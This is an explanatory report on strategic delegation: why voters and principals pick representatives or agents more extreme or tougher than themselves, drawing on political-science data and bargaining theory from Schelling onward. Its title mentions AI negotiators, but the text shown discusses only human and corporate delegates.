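# Why voters and states choose representatives more hawkish or extreme than themselves, and what this suggests about AI negotiators

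## The gap between voters and their representatives, and the basic terms

In the United States, elected officials tend to be further from the political centre than the people who elect them. Similarly, a union may send its most stubborn member to wage talks, and a government may assign a treaty negotiation to a minister who dislikes the treaty. Political scientists and economists have many explanations for this. One family of explanations, called strategic delegation, starts from the fact that representatives rarely decide alone. When they have to bargain or vote with other representatives, they may get a better result for the people they represent by not sharing those people's preferences.

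The gap appears first in how voters see candidates. *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections* (McMurray, 2022) uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey in which people place themselves and the presidential candidates on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Across twelve elections between 1972 and 2016, 89% of Americans rated both major candidates at least as extreme as themselves, and 12% rated both at least as moderate. (The figures add up to more than 100% because ties count towards both.) Ties inflate the first figure, since people who placed themselves at the exact midpoint could not rate anyone as more moderate, but the imbalance is still very large.

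The gap was still there in 2024. Just after that year's election, Third Way, a group aligned with the Democratic Party, polled 1,600 voters in seven battleground states. On a scale from 0 (completely liberal) to 10 (completely conservative), voters placed themselves at 5.63 on average, Kamala Harris at 2.45 and Donald Trump at 7.78 (de la Fuente and Erickson, *What Voters Told Democrats in 2024*, 2024). These are perceptions, and each campaign had good reason to portray the other as extreme.

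Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, estimated and compared the ideal points of voters and members of Congress. A person's ideal point is the policy they like best on a line of possible policies. A voter who wants a sales tax of 6%, and finds 5% and 7% equally second-best, has an ideal point of 6%. Researchers can infer a member's ideal point from hundreds of recorded votes, but ordinary voters have no such record. So Bafumi and Herron used a 2006 internet survey in which respondents took positions, as if they were members themselves, on bills that Congress had voted on, such as the renewal of the Patriot Act. Because both groups took positions on the same bills, Bafumi and Herron could place them on the same scale.

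The statistical model also comes from exam scoring. It gives the probability that a person says yes on an issue as

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βθ)),

where θ is the person's ideal point (low for the left, high for the right), β measures how sharply the issue divides left from right, and α how readily people in the middle say yes. On an issue with α = 0 and β = 2, someone at θ = 1 says yes with probability 0.88 and someone at θ = −1 with probability 0.12. The comparison depends on α and β being the same for a voter at a computer as for a legislator on the floor.

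Very few voters were more extreme than the member of their own party who represented them in the House. Among Democrats with a Democratic representative, the share was 4.1% in the Congress of 2005–06 and 5.5% in the next one. Among Republicans with a Republican representative, it was 8.7% and then 7.3%. For the Senate, Bafumi and Herron took the 36 states with enough respondents and compared each senator, in each of the two Congresses, with the state's median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in all 144 comparisons. This gap arises only partly because senators represent their own party's voters. Where the sample allowed a test, 33 of 40 senators in the first Congress and 31 of 40 in the second were significantly more extreme than the median voter of their own party in their state.

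One consequence is what Bafumi and Herron call leapfrog representation, in which a seat passes from a member on one side of the voters in the middle to a member on the other. In Virginia in 2006, the Democrat Jim Webb, with an estimated ideal point of −0.94, defeated the Republican senator George Allen, at 1.66. (The scale puts one Oregon Democrat at −1 and one Indiana Republican at 1.) The median position in the House also moved that year, from the right of the median American voter to the left. The average distance between voters and their House members hardly changed, going from 1.55 to 1.58.

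The gap also affects policy. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found that when legislators' ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. The size of the gap is open to dispute. A similar study by Jessee in 2009 found that voters held more extreme positions than senators, and Kendall (2026), in *Party Pressure and Representation*, attributes much of the gap in House votes to party pressure.

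### Why the gap is a puzzle

The simplest theory of elections predicts no gap between the winner and the median voter. Suppose five voters have ideal points at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and each votes for the nearer of two candidates. The median voter is at 5. A candidate at 5 beats a rival at 8 by four votes to one, and also beats a rival at any other point. Both candidates therefore move to 5, where neither can gain by moving away. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side's choice is the best it can make given the other's.

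It makes little difference if candidates care more about policy than about office, because they have to win before they can change policy. McMurray points out that, by the same reasoning, even donors and activists with extreme views should want a moderate nominee, since an extreme one would lose to the other side. There is also good evidence that elections penalise extremists, yet extremists frequently win.

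But the theory assumes that the winner's platform becomes policy, and for most offices it does not. A member of the House has one vote in 435, a president needs Congress to pass a budget, and a trade minister needs another government to sign any agreement. A voter who cares about the resulting policy therefore has to consider what policy would result from bargaining if she elected a candidate, which may be quite different from the policy the candidate wants.

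### The terms of a bargain

Most of the terms come from economics, and a house sale illustrates them. The owner is the principal, the person, electorate or state on whose behalf someone else acts. The estate agent is the delegate, the person or machine that bargains, votes or decides for a principal. The agent's mandate is the set of instructions, incentives or preferences she acts on. An instruction to accept nothing below £220,000 is a mandate, and so is a commission of 2% on the price.

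If the talks fail, the owner keeps a house worth £200,000 to her and the buyer keeps his money. This is the disagreement outcome, what each side gets if they make no deal. Suppose the buyer would pay up to £260,000 for the house. A sale then creates a surplus of £60,000, the total gain over the disagreement outcome. The price determines only how the two sides split this surplus. At £230,000 each side gains £30,000, while at £250,000 the owner gains £50,000 and the buyer £10,000.

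In politics the principal is usually a group of people, so theorists have to decide whose preferences count as the principal's. They mostly use the median voter's preferences to represent the whole electorate. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008) does this for electoral districts. The assumption is more a simplification than a description, since people in the same district may want their delegate to do very different things.

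### What counts as strategic delegation

Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from one's own because of how others will respond or what the joint decision will be. Harstad writes the difference in preferences as d. A district's median voter values a public project at v, her delegate values it at v + d, and she chooses d when she chooses the delegate. If v is 10 and she picks d = −3, her delegate values the project at only 7.

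Her reason is harder to identify. One test is to imagine that the delegate could settle the matter alone, with nobody to persuade, outvote or frighten. Leaving aside skill and knowledge, the voter would then want a copy of herself, d = 0. If she wants a different d when other people take part in the decision, their presence explains the change.

Strategic delegation differs from the ordinary problem that people who act for us may not serve our interests. An estate agent may be lazy, or may push for a quick sale because she wants her commission this month. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* distinguishes agency problems, which arise between the principal and the delegate, from the strategic value of a delegation contract, which comes from its effect on a third party, such as the buyer who faces a seller's intermediary. The same contract may have to address both. An owner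 who promises her agent a large bonus for any price above £250,000 is trying to make the agent work harder, and perhaps also to convince the buyer that the agent will hold out for a high price.

A gap between voters and representatives is therefore not, by itself, evidence of strategic delegation. A voter near the average in the 2024 poll had to choose between candidates she placed at about 2.5 and 7.8. Both were more extreme than she was, so she may have chosen a more extreme delegate without thinking about bargaining in Washington. Bafumi and Herron's estimates have the same limit, because they record who won but not why people voted for them. Evidence of a strategic motive would have to show voters changing their choice of delegate when the bargaining changes, for example when an office gains or loses the power to decide alone.

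### Extreme, tough and hawkish

Journalists use "hardliner" for several kinds of people, and treating them as the same leads to mistakes in arguments about delegation. In this report, an extreme delegate has an ideal point further out on the policy line than the principal's. A tough delegate concedes little in bargaining, perhaps because he is patient, has strict instructions, or would lose little if talks broke down. A hawkish delegate is more willing than most to threaten or use force.

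Suppose a spending bill can land anywhere between 0 and 100, and an opponent who wants 10 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. One possible delegate has an ideal point of 50 and will reject anything below 49. Another has an ideal point of 90 but fears a government shutdown so much that he will accept anything from 40 upwards. The opponent also wants to avoid a shutdown and knows the lowest offer each delegate will accept, so he offers the first 49 and the second 40. A principal whose ideal point is 60 should therefore send the moderate rather than the extremist, even though the moderate wants less spending than she does.

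Harstad's model contains a political version of this. Districts bargain over a joint project and over payments between them, and a delegate who cares less about the project is in less of a hurry to see it approved, so he can hold out for better terms. But an enthusiast is easier to satisfy and so more likely to be included in the winning coalition. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the size of the majority that the rules require. Klumpp (2010) reaches a related result for a legislature in which one member, drawn at random, makes a proposal and the others accept or reject it. Voters there may elect representatives who favour less change than they do, as insurance against extreme policies, so a representative can be hard to win over without being extreme.

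Toughness can also make extreme representatives look moderate. Some of the most left-wing Democrats in the House vote against their own party's bills, probably because they think the bills do not go far enough, and the usual statistical models treat these votes the same as votes by moderates. Those models ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When the political scientists Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis allowed for protest votes, the same members ranked as six of the seven most liberal, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*.

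Readiness to use force is also distinct from unwillingness to compromise. One foreign minister may refuse for twenty years to give up a border village but never consider sending troops over it, while another may order air strikes within the week and then settle for half of what she asked for. We could infer little from this about either minister's views on taxes.

Theorists have proposed six main reasons for choosing a representative unlike oneself. A delegate who cares less about reaching agreement may get a better deal. One who needs a parliament or a referendum to ratify the deal can refuse terms that would be rejected there. Where many districts share the cost of public spending, each may gain from a representative who wants more of it. Where countries contribute separately to a common good such as a stable climate, each may gain from a delegate who cares less about it and leaves the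 effort to others. Voters who expect parties to compromise may choose one more extreme than themselves so that the compromise ends up close to what they want. A country may also want a leader more willing to fight than it is, in the hope that its rivals will concede more. These reasons can conflict, since a representative who wants more spending is useful when districts share the cost but not when a country hopes to free-ride on others' contributions.

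## Why a tougher bargaining agent can win a better deal

The classic argument for sending a delegate who will not budge comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) notes that negotiators look for deals that leave both sides better off, as when an insurance firm offers a client cash instead of repairing the car. But the essay is about how they divide the gain, where more for one side means less for the other. Schelling came up with the main idea in graduate school and, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

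Suppose there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. At any point in the range, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other knows this, so the situation alone doesn't determine which deal they reach. Each side holds out or concedes depending on what it expects the other to accept. If one side loses the ability to concede, and the other can see this, the other must choose between the terms on offer and no deal. It accepts the terms because they are still better than no deal. A negotiator can therefore gain from commitment, which means visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to concede later.

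Schelling's example is a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He could say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so he would do better to make $16,000 his real limit. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, but then he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. He could instead bet a third person $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he will not pay more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would cost him over $21,000 including the lost bet, which is more than it is worth to him, and he need only show the seller the contract. The bet has to be large enough, because with a bet of $3,000 he would still be willing to pay up to $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would ask for that much.

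### Two ways to use an agent

Few people can place such a bet, but many can send someone else to bargain. Schelling describes two ways to benefit from this. One is to give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change. If a company's directors authorise their agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, she cannot offer more, and the seller gains nothing by arguing with her. A messenger whom nobody can reach before the deadline cannot change the offer either.

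The other is to use an agent with her own incentives. After a car accident, a private citizen who threatens to sue may well be bluffing, because a lawsuit is expensive and he will probably never need to make the threat again. An insurance company has thousands of other accidents to settle, so although it is free to concede, it has good reason to carry out its threats and protect its reputation. Elections work more like this, since voters can seldom give a representative binding instructions but can choose what kind of person to send. Real stubbornness is also more convincing than an act. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

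An agent's own incentives can also make her softer, as when an estate agent wants a quick sale so she can collect her commission. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* finds that a linear contract, such as a fixed percentage of the price, is best for a seller when the contract does not affect the buyer. A seller who wants the buyer to face a tough agent may need a different contract, such as one with a bonus for a high price.

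### What a limit is worth

Suppose the buyer values the house at $20,000, the seller values it at $12,000, and the two sides always split the difference between the most that one will pay and the least that the other will accept. If they bargain in person, the price is $16,000 and each gains $4,000. If the buyer sends an agent who will pay at most $16,000, the possible prices run only from $12,000 to $16,000, and the price falls to $14,000. The total surplus is still $8,000, but the buyer now gains $6,000 of it and the seller $2,000.

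With a limit of L, the price is (L + 12,000)/2, so lowering the limit by $1,000 lowers the price by $500. A buyer who knew the seller's valuation and expected the seller to care only about money would lower the limit almost to $12,000 and take nearly all of the surplus.

Real sellers may not accept this. Schelling himself allowed for a seller so enraged that she withholds the house out of spite. The ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the proposal, provides plenty of evidence of such behaviour. Rejection usually leaves responders with nothing, yet they are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less, as Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. A price of $14,000 gives the seller of the house 25% of the surplus. Any limit below $15,200 would give her less than 20%, so the most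 profitable limit is probably well above the lowest one she could afford to accept.

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested commitment directly. Two people had €12 to divide. One proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cares only about money should demand €10, since this leaves the proposer with the same €2 as no deal. Responders demanded only about half of the €12. They still did better than responders did without commitment, when proposers kept the larger share, but they gained much less than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best.

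A seller can also try to get round a commitment. With the bet, she can look for the person the buyer bet with and offer him a small sum to release the buyer from it. If he refuses, she will sell for $16,000 and he will get nothing, so he gains by accepting. The buyer can then pay up to $20,000 again. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments merely bring another person into the negotiation, in the hope that he will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way.

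The same problem arises with agents. If the buyer's agent would lose a $500 bonus by paying $18,000 instead of $16,000, the seller can offer the agent $600 and still come out $1,400 ahead. In many settings this would be a bribe, so the strength of the commitment depends partly on the law. Schelling suggested two ways to make contracts harder to undo. The buyer could bet with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the talks, or he could deal with a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

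### When both sides send tough agents

The seller can choose an agent too. If the buyer's agent has a limit of $16,000, the seller's best reply is an agent who refuses anything below $16,000. A lower minimum would reduce the price, and a higher one would prevent the sale. For the same reasons, the buyer's best reply to a minimum of $16,000 is a limit of exactly $16,000, so these two limits are a Nash equilibrium. Any other matching pair between $12,000 and $20,000 is also an equilibrium. If both limits are $13,000, the buyer gets $7,000 of the surplus, and if both are $19,000, he gets $1,000. The theory therefore doesn't predict which side will do well when both can commit.

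If the buyer's agent will pay at most $16,000 and the seller's agent will accept no less than $17,000, they can't agree on a price. The $8,000 surplus is lost, even though the buyer and the seller would both be happy with $16,500. Failing to trade can even be an equilibrium. If the buyer's agent will pay no more than $12,000 and the seller's agent will take no less than $20,000, neither principal gains if only one of them changes agents, because getting a deal would mean giving the other side the entire surplus.

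Such a clash couldn't happen if people committed instantly and in public, because the first to speak would win. It can happen in Schelling's example of bargaining by letter. There, a commitment binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives, and by then she may have signed one of her own. Someone known to be out of reach of letters has an advantage, since no letter can deter her from committing.

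People may also avoid a clash because one pair of limits stands out. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains that anything in a game's setting or history that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which makes it rational for them to play it. For the house, $16,000 stands out because it is a round number and an equal split. In another version of Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, proposer and responder could commit simultaneously, and both tended to commit to half. By the later rounds, players lost almost no money in either version with commitment, but they were still losing money to rejections in the ordinary ultimatum game.

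This is good evidence that mutual commitment need not end in breakdown. But the players knew they had €12 to divide, so the equal split was obvious. Two governments disputing fishing rights may disagree about what an equal split would be.

When the sides are less sure of each other, a breakdown can result from sensible choices. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's agent has a minimum of $14,000 with probability 1/4, $16,000 with probability 1/2 and $18,000 with probability 1/4. If he gives his own agent a limit of $18,000, he is certain to get the house and gains $3,000 on average. With a limit of $16,000, he gains $5,000, $4,000 or nothing, depending on the seller's minimum, which averages $3,250. A limit of $14,000 averages only $1,500. His best choice is therefore $16,000, which leaves a one-in-four chance of losing the house. That average is still less than the $4,000 he would have gained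 for certain if both sides had bargained in person.

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) studies negotiators who must pay a small amount to make a binding commitment. Someone who expects the other side to insist on half can take the remaining half without paying to commit. This undermines the peaceful outcomes in which both sides commit to compatible demands. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain after the players rule out strategies that always do worse than some alternative. In two of them, one player gets the entire surplus, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets commitments last for some time and then lapse at random, which leads to a war of attrition and late agreement.

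Toughness can also be a matter of degree. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, has each player choose a level of toughness, where more toughness always brings a greater risk of breakdown. With identical players, the only equilibrium is an equal split. But the split applies only if the talks succeed. As a simple case, let the two levels be s and t, let the first player's share be s/(s + t), and let the talks fail with probability s + t. The first player can then expect

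(1 − s − t) · s/(s + t)

of the surplus. In equilibrium both players choose 1/4, and the talks fail half the time. On average each gets a quarter of the surplus, or $2,000 in the case of the house. Both would do better if both were gentler, but neither gains by being gentler alone. If the first player lowers s to 0.2, her expected share falls from 0.25 to about 0.244.

With more than two parties, the danger depends on the voting rule. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, while every equilibrium is efficient under majority or supermajority rule. If a majority is enough, the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

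Principals might also act together to limit the damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two hypothetical countries that both want the same oil-rich desert and fear a military conflict if both insist on it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves neither country worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. Under some assumptions, the problem of finding such a change is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

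### Delegates who worry less about failure

A fixed limit is a crude form of toughness, and a delegate may also get a better deal because she minds the risk of failure less. Economists usually model this with the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Let x be the buyer's share of the surplus, and let the gains be x^a for the buyer and (1 − x)^b for the seller, where a and b lie between 0 and 1 and measure each side's tolerance for risk. Someone with an exponent of 1 finds half of the surplus as good as a coin toss for all of it. Someone with an exponent of 1/2 finds a quarter of the surplus as good as the same coin toss, because the square root of 1/4 is 1/2.

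The solution maximises x^a(1 − x)^b. The same x maximises the logarithm, a ln x + b ln(1 − x), and setting the derivative to zero gives a/x = b/(1 − x), so

x = a/(a + b).

If both sides have an exponent of 1/2, each gets half. If the buyer then sends an agent with an exponent of 1, his share rises to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. On the house, he gains about $5,333 instead of $4,000 and pays about $14,667. The agent gets this better price because she is less willing than the buyer to give up money for certainty, and she does it without making a threat or ruling out any price. If the seller also finds an agent with an exponent of 1, the shares are equal again, but this time the talks don't break down.

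Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who divide a single good and can misstate their attitude to risk. Each does best by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as the rules allow, whatever the other does. If neither may claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be indifferent to it and split the good equally. A principal who chooses a delegate does not need to lie, because they can pick someone who really has the preferences they would otherwise have to fake.

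Misstating preferences benefits the person who was more afraid of risk to begin with. If the buyer has an exponent of 1/2 and the seller has 1, honest bargaining gives the buyer a third. The buyer can get half by distorting his preferences, while the seller cannot exaggerate any further. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, uses a similar example to show how much the outcome depends on the ban on claiming to enjoy risk. Without the ban, equilibria can give the more cautious side anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever can commit first chooses among them. In some equilibria, both sides claim so much that they cannot agree, and in Gómez's model a coin toss then decides who gets everything.

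When there are several goods, people can also misstate which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the outcome can still be good. Two heirs dividing some land and paintings, for example, could give themselves equal amounts of play money and trade at prices that make demand equal supply. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, Sobel proved that any such market outcome is also an equilibrium when both heirs misstate their preferences. But the heirs may not reach such an outcome, because there are other equilibria and, as Kıbrıs (2002) notes in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, neither heir has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

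*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) examines bargaining in which both sides delegate. The parties choose their negotiators at the same time, and the negotiators then bargain. In the main case, each party sends someone whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had represented themselves.

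### Why some distortion pays in almost every game

These results all concern particular kinds of bargaining. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved much more generally in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007) that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some degree of distortion leaves the player better off by her true goals. Their main result assumes that the other players can see the distortion.

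The reason is simple, as Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, explain. Suppose that a player's true payoff Π depends on her own action x and her opponent's action y, and that a small bias τ affects both actions. Her payoff then changes at the rate

dΠ/dτ = (∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ).

A player without bias has already chosen the best x, so ∂Π/∂x is zero and the first term vanishes. This leaves the effect of the opponent's reaction, which is usually not zero. A very small bias therefore has almost no direct effect on the player's payoff, but it can noticeably change what the opponent does. If that change hurts the player, a bias in the opposite direction will help.

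Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. Then the owners of one firm appoint a manager who acts as if every unit brought in an extra 3. If the rival still made 40 units, the manager would make 41.5 and the firm's profit would fall to 1,597.75. But the rival notices the manager's bias and cuts its output to 39, so the manager makes 42 and the firm's profit rises to 1,638.

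If both firms appoint such managers, each makes 41 units and earns only 1,558. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) shows that delegation hurts all firms when they choose output simultaneously, as they do here. When firms choose in turn, delegation benefits those that move late and hurts those that move early.

Whether the theorem supports choosing a tough delegate depends on how the opponent responds. The aggressive manager in the example helps the owners because the rival backs off. If the firms competed on price, the owners might prefer a manager who likes high prices, since the rival would then tend to raise its price too. Similarly, a principal whose opponent responds to stubbornness by becoming more stubborn may do better with an accommodating delegate.

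Heifetz and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why evolutionary competition does not eliminate people whose preferences differ from their material interests. To study this question for tough bargainers, Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, modelled a population whose members meet at random to bargain, and in which the more successful biases become more common. For one class of bargaining procedures, the population becomes moderately tough. Toughness can also survive without benefiting the population. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough bargaining can persist in a game where both sides make demands, even if it wastes almost all of the surplus. In the ultimatum game it dies out, unless the proposer can see that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

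## Why the other side must see the mandate and believe it will hold

In most of these examples, the opponent knew what kind of delegate he faced, and the principal could not change her mind halfway through the talks. These conditions are separate: a mandate is observable if the opponent knows it, and irrevocable if the principal cannot quietly change it. Suppose the house buyer shows the seller a signed letter that limits his agent to $16,000, but keeps his phone on. The mandate is observable, but he can still revoke it by calling the agent. If he instead gives the agent the limit in private and then boards a ship with no signal, the mandate is irrevocable but the seller doesn't know about it.

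### A small ultimatum game

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer only $1 or $5 out of $6, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays in person and cares only about money accepts either offer, so the proposer offers $1. The responder can instead send a delegate. A weak contract pays the delegate for accepting any offer, and a tough one pays only for accepting $5 or rejecting $1. If the proposer sees a tough contract and knows it will hold, he offers $5, because the delegate would reject $1 and leave him with nothing.

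Now suppose the proposer can't see the delegate's contract. His offer can then depend only on what he believes about the contract, so the responder can't improve it by secretly replacing a weak contract with a tough one. If he offers $1, a delegate with a tough contract rejects it and she loses the dollar. If he offers $5, she gets $5 under either contract. If he thinks the contract is tough with probability p, offering $1 earns him $5(1 − p) on average and offering $5 earns him $1, so he offers $5 only if p is above 4/5. The responder can't raise p just by saying her delegate is tough, since she would say so either way.

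A visible contract also fails if the responder can change it freely. The proposer ignores it and offers $1. The responder and her delegate both gain by tearing up the contract and sharing the dollar, because otherwise they get nothing. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation has no commitment power, whether contracts are visible or hidden, if principal and delegate have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost throughout the game. But even a modest obstacle to renegotiation can restore that power. In this example, renegotiating gains them only $1, so if the legal fees are higher than that, the delegate keeps the tough contract and the proposer should offer $5.

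### When a secret mandate still matters

Katz (1991) gives the best-known negative result, arguing in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. Katz assumed that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent.

In the previous section's example of two competing firms, the aggressive manager helped the owners only because the rival cut its output in response. If the rival doesn't know the manager is aggressive, its output stays the same, and the owners lose profit because their manager produces too much. They would then be better off with a manager who maximizes profit, and the rival can work this out.

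The ultimatum game is less clear-cut because it has two Nash equilibrium outcomes. In one, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts. In the other, he offers $5 because he expects her to reject $1. Economists usually dismiss the second outcome because a responder who received the $1 offer would take it, but a delegate with a tough contract would reject it. So even a secret contract can make an empty threat real, and if the proposer expects such a contract, he offers $5.

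Koçkesen and Ok prove a general version of this. They assume that the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, that only one side can delegate, and that nobody can renegotiate the contract. The opponent knows he faces a delegate but can't see the delegate's contract. If hiring a delegate costs little enough, the principal can get her payoff from any Nash equilibrium of the original game that meets two conditions. She must do at least as well in it as she would by playing in person, and the opponent's strategy must be sensible after every possible move. If the players move simultaneously and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, as with the two firms, delegating under a secret contract doesn't change the outcome.

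That makes the better outcome possible but not certain, because the proposer may still expect a weak contract and offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok think that a proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should infer that the delegate is tough. Suppose a delegate costs the responder $0.50. If she were known for sending weak delegates, she would be offered $1 and keep $0.50. She could keep the whole dollar by coming herself, so she would have no reason to hire a weak delegate. Koçkesen and Ok formalize this reasoning and prove that a principal who has a better Nash equilibrium to aim for will always delegate if the cost is low enough.

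The proposer may not reason this way, and may simply think that the responder was busy. In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, responders who used a delegate whose terms were hidden got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. Koçkesen and Ok object that the experiment did not match their model, since the player who delegated could not choose to play in person. Still, the theory works only if proposers expect a delegate to be less willing to accept a low offer, and these proposers expected the opposite.

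*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which hidden delegation helps, even when players could play for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the opponent is to observe the delegation. The chance of observation can make a large difference. Suppose the tough contract in the ultimatum game leaks with probability q before the proposer makes his offer, and he offers $1 if he learns nothing. Leaving aside the delegate's fee, a tough contract earns the responder $5q on average, while a weak one earns her $1, so the tough contract is better if q is above 1/5. The proposer can work this out too, so in that case he should expect a tough contract and offer $5 even when nothing has leaked.

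*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the theory to games in which both sides can sign secret contracts. The predictions are then less precise. According to Koçkesen and Ok, when both sides delegate, the possible payoffs include those of every Nash equilibrium in which each side gets more than it could guarantee itself.

### Evolution when preferences are hidden

The theorem that some distortion of preferences is almost always advantageous also relies on other people seeing the distortion. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied a population that interacts in subgroups and in which more successful preferences spread. If people cannot see each other's preferences and there are many subgroups, self-interest is locally stable in essentially any standard setting, meaning that a few people with other preferences cannot displace it.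 In many settings, self-interest also comes to dominate whatever mix of preferences the population starts with.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who are matched at random to play a two-person game. Players see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. A stable outcome must be efficient if they always see them, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its real payoffs if they never do. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, both players therefore cheat when preferences are hidden.

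A mandate may still work if the other side sees it imperfectly. In an example in *What to Maximize If You Must*, biased preferences survive even though opponents see them with some error. Heifetz and colleagues could not prove this in general, because games with imperfect observation often have many equilibria close together. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that even when preferences are hidden, evolution favours a mixture of selfishness and doing what would be right if everyone did the same, if similar people tend to meet. This result matters little for a principal choosing a delegate for a single negotiation, unless similar delegates tend to face each other.

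### Renegotiation when one partner cannot see the offer

The argument against renegotiable contracts assumed that both parties know what the opponent has offered. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) drop this assumption in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. In their main example, a low offer is worth 1 to the responder and a high offer 3. She plays the game herself but first signs a contract with an outsider, much like Schelling's house buyer with his bet. The outsider gets a fee but must give back 1 if she rejects the offer. He sees whether she accepts, but not what the offer was.

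After a low offer, she gets 1 minus the fee whether she accepts or rejects, so she is willing to reject. She and the outsider could do better if they lowered the fee and she accepted. But she would also like a lower fee after a high offer, and he can't tell which offer she has received. If he assumes it was high, he refuses, and the original contract stays in force. The proposer therefore makes the high offer.

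The result depends on the outsider never being able to verify the offer, and on which game is being played. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, a renegotiable contract achieves nothing. They also describe earlier work by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a public contract with its labour union to deter a competitor from entering the market. The firm later learns something the union does not know, which makes renegotiation difficult enough for the contract to keep some of its deterrent effect.

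### Delegates who must work, or who know more

So far the delegate has only had to say yes or no, but most delegates also have to put in effort. Katz showed that in such cases, contract terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk with one can also commit the agent, even if the contract is secret. For example, a rival who never sees a salesman's contract may still know that most salesmen work on commission, and can guess from this how he will behave.

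*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies a seller who wants her agent both to work hard and to hold out for a high price. The contract is public and she can't renegotiate it, but she doesn't know what the buyer would pay. She can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying a commission on anything above it. Leaving effort aside, suppose a painting is worth nothing to the seller and anywhere from $0 to $900 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. If the agent and the buyer always split the difference between the minimum and the buyer's valuation, the seller earns $225 on average with no minimum. Her best minimum is $300, which raises her average earnings to $300 but loses one sale in three.

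In one of the paper's examples that includes the agent's effort, 39% of negotiations fail and about 16% of the total surplus is lost, yet the seller expects to gain over 65% more than if she had ignored the contract's effect on the buyer. The right balance between the minimum and the agent's incentives depends on what the effort achieves. If it makes the agent a better bargainer, a higher minimum goes with weaker incentives, and the seller gives more able agents more discretion. If it only helps to find buyers, the minimum and the incentives have no fixed relationship.

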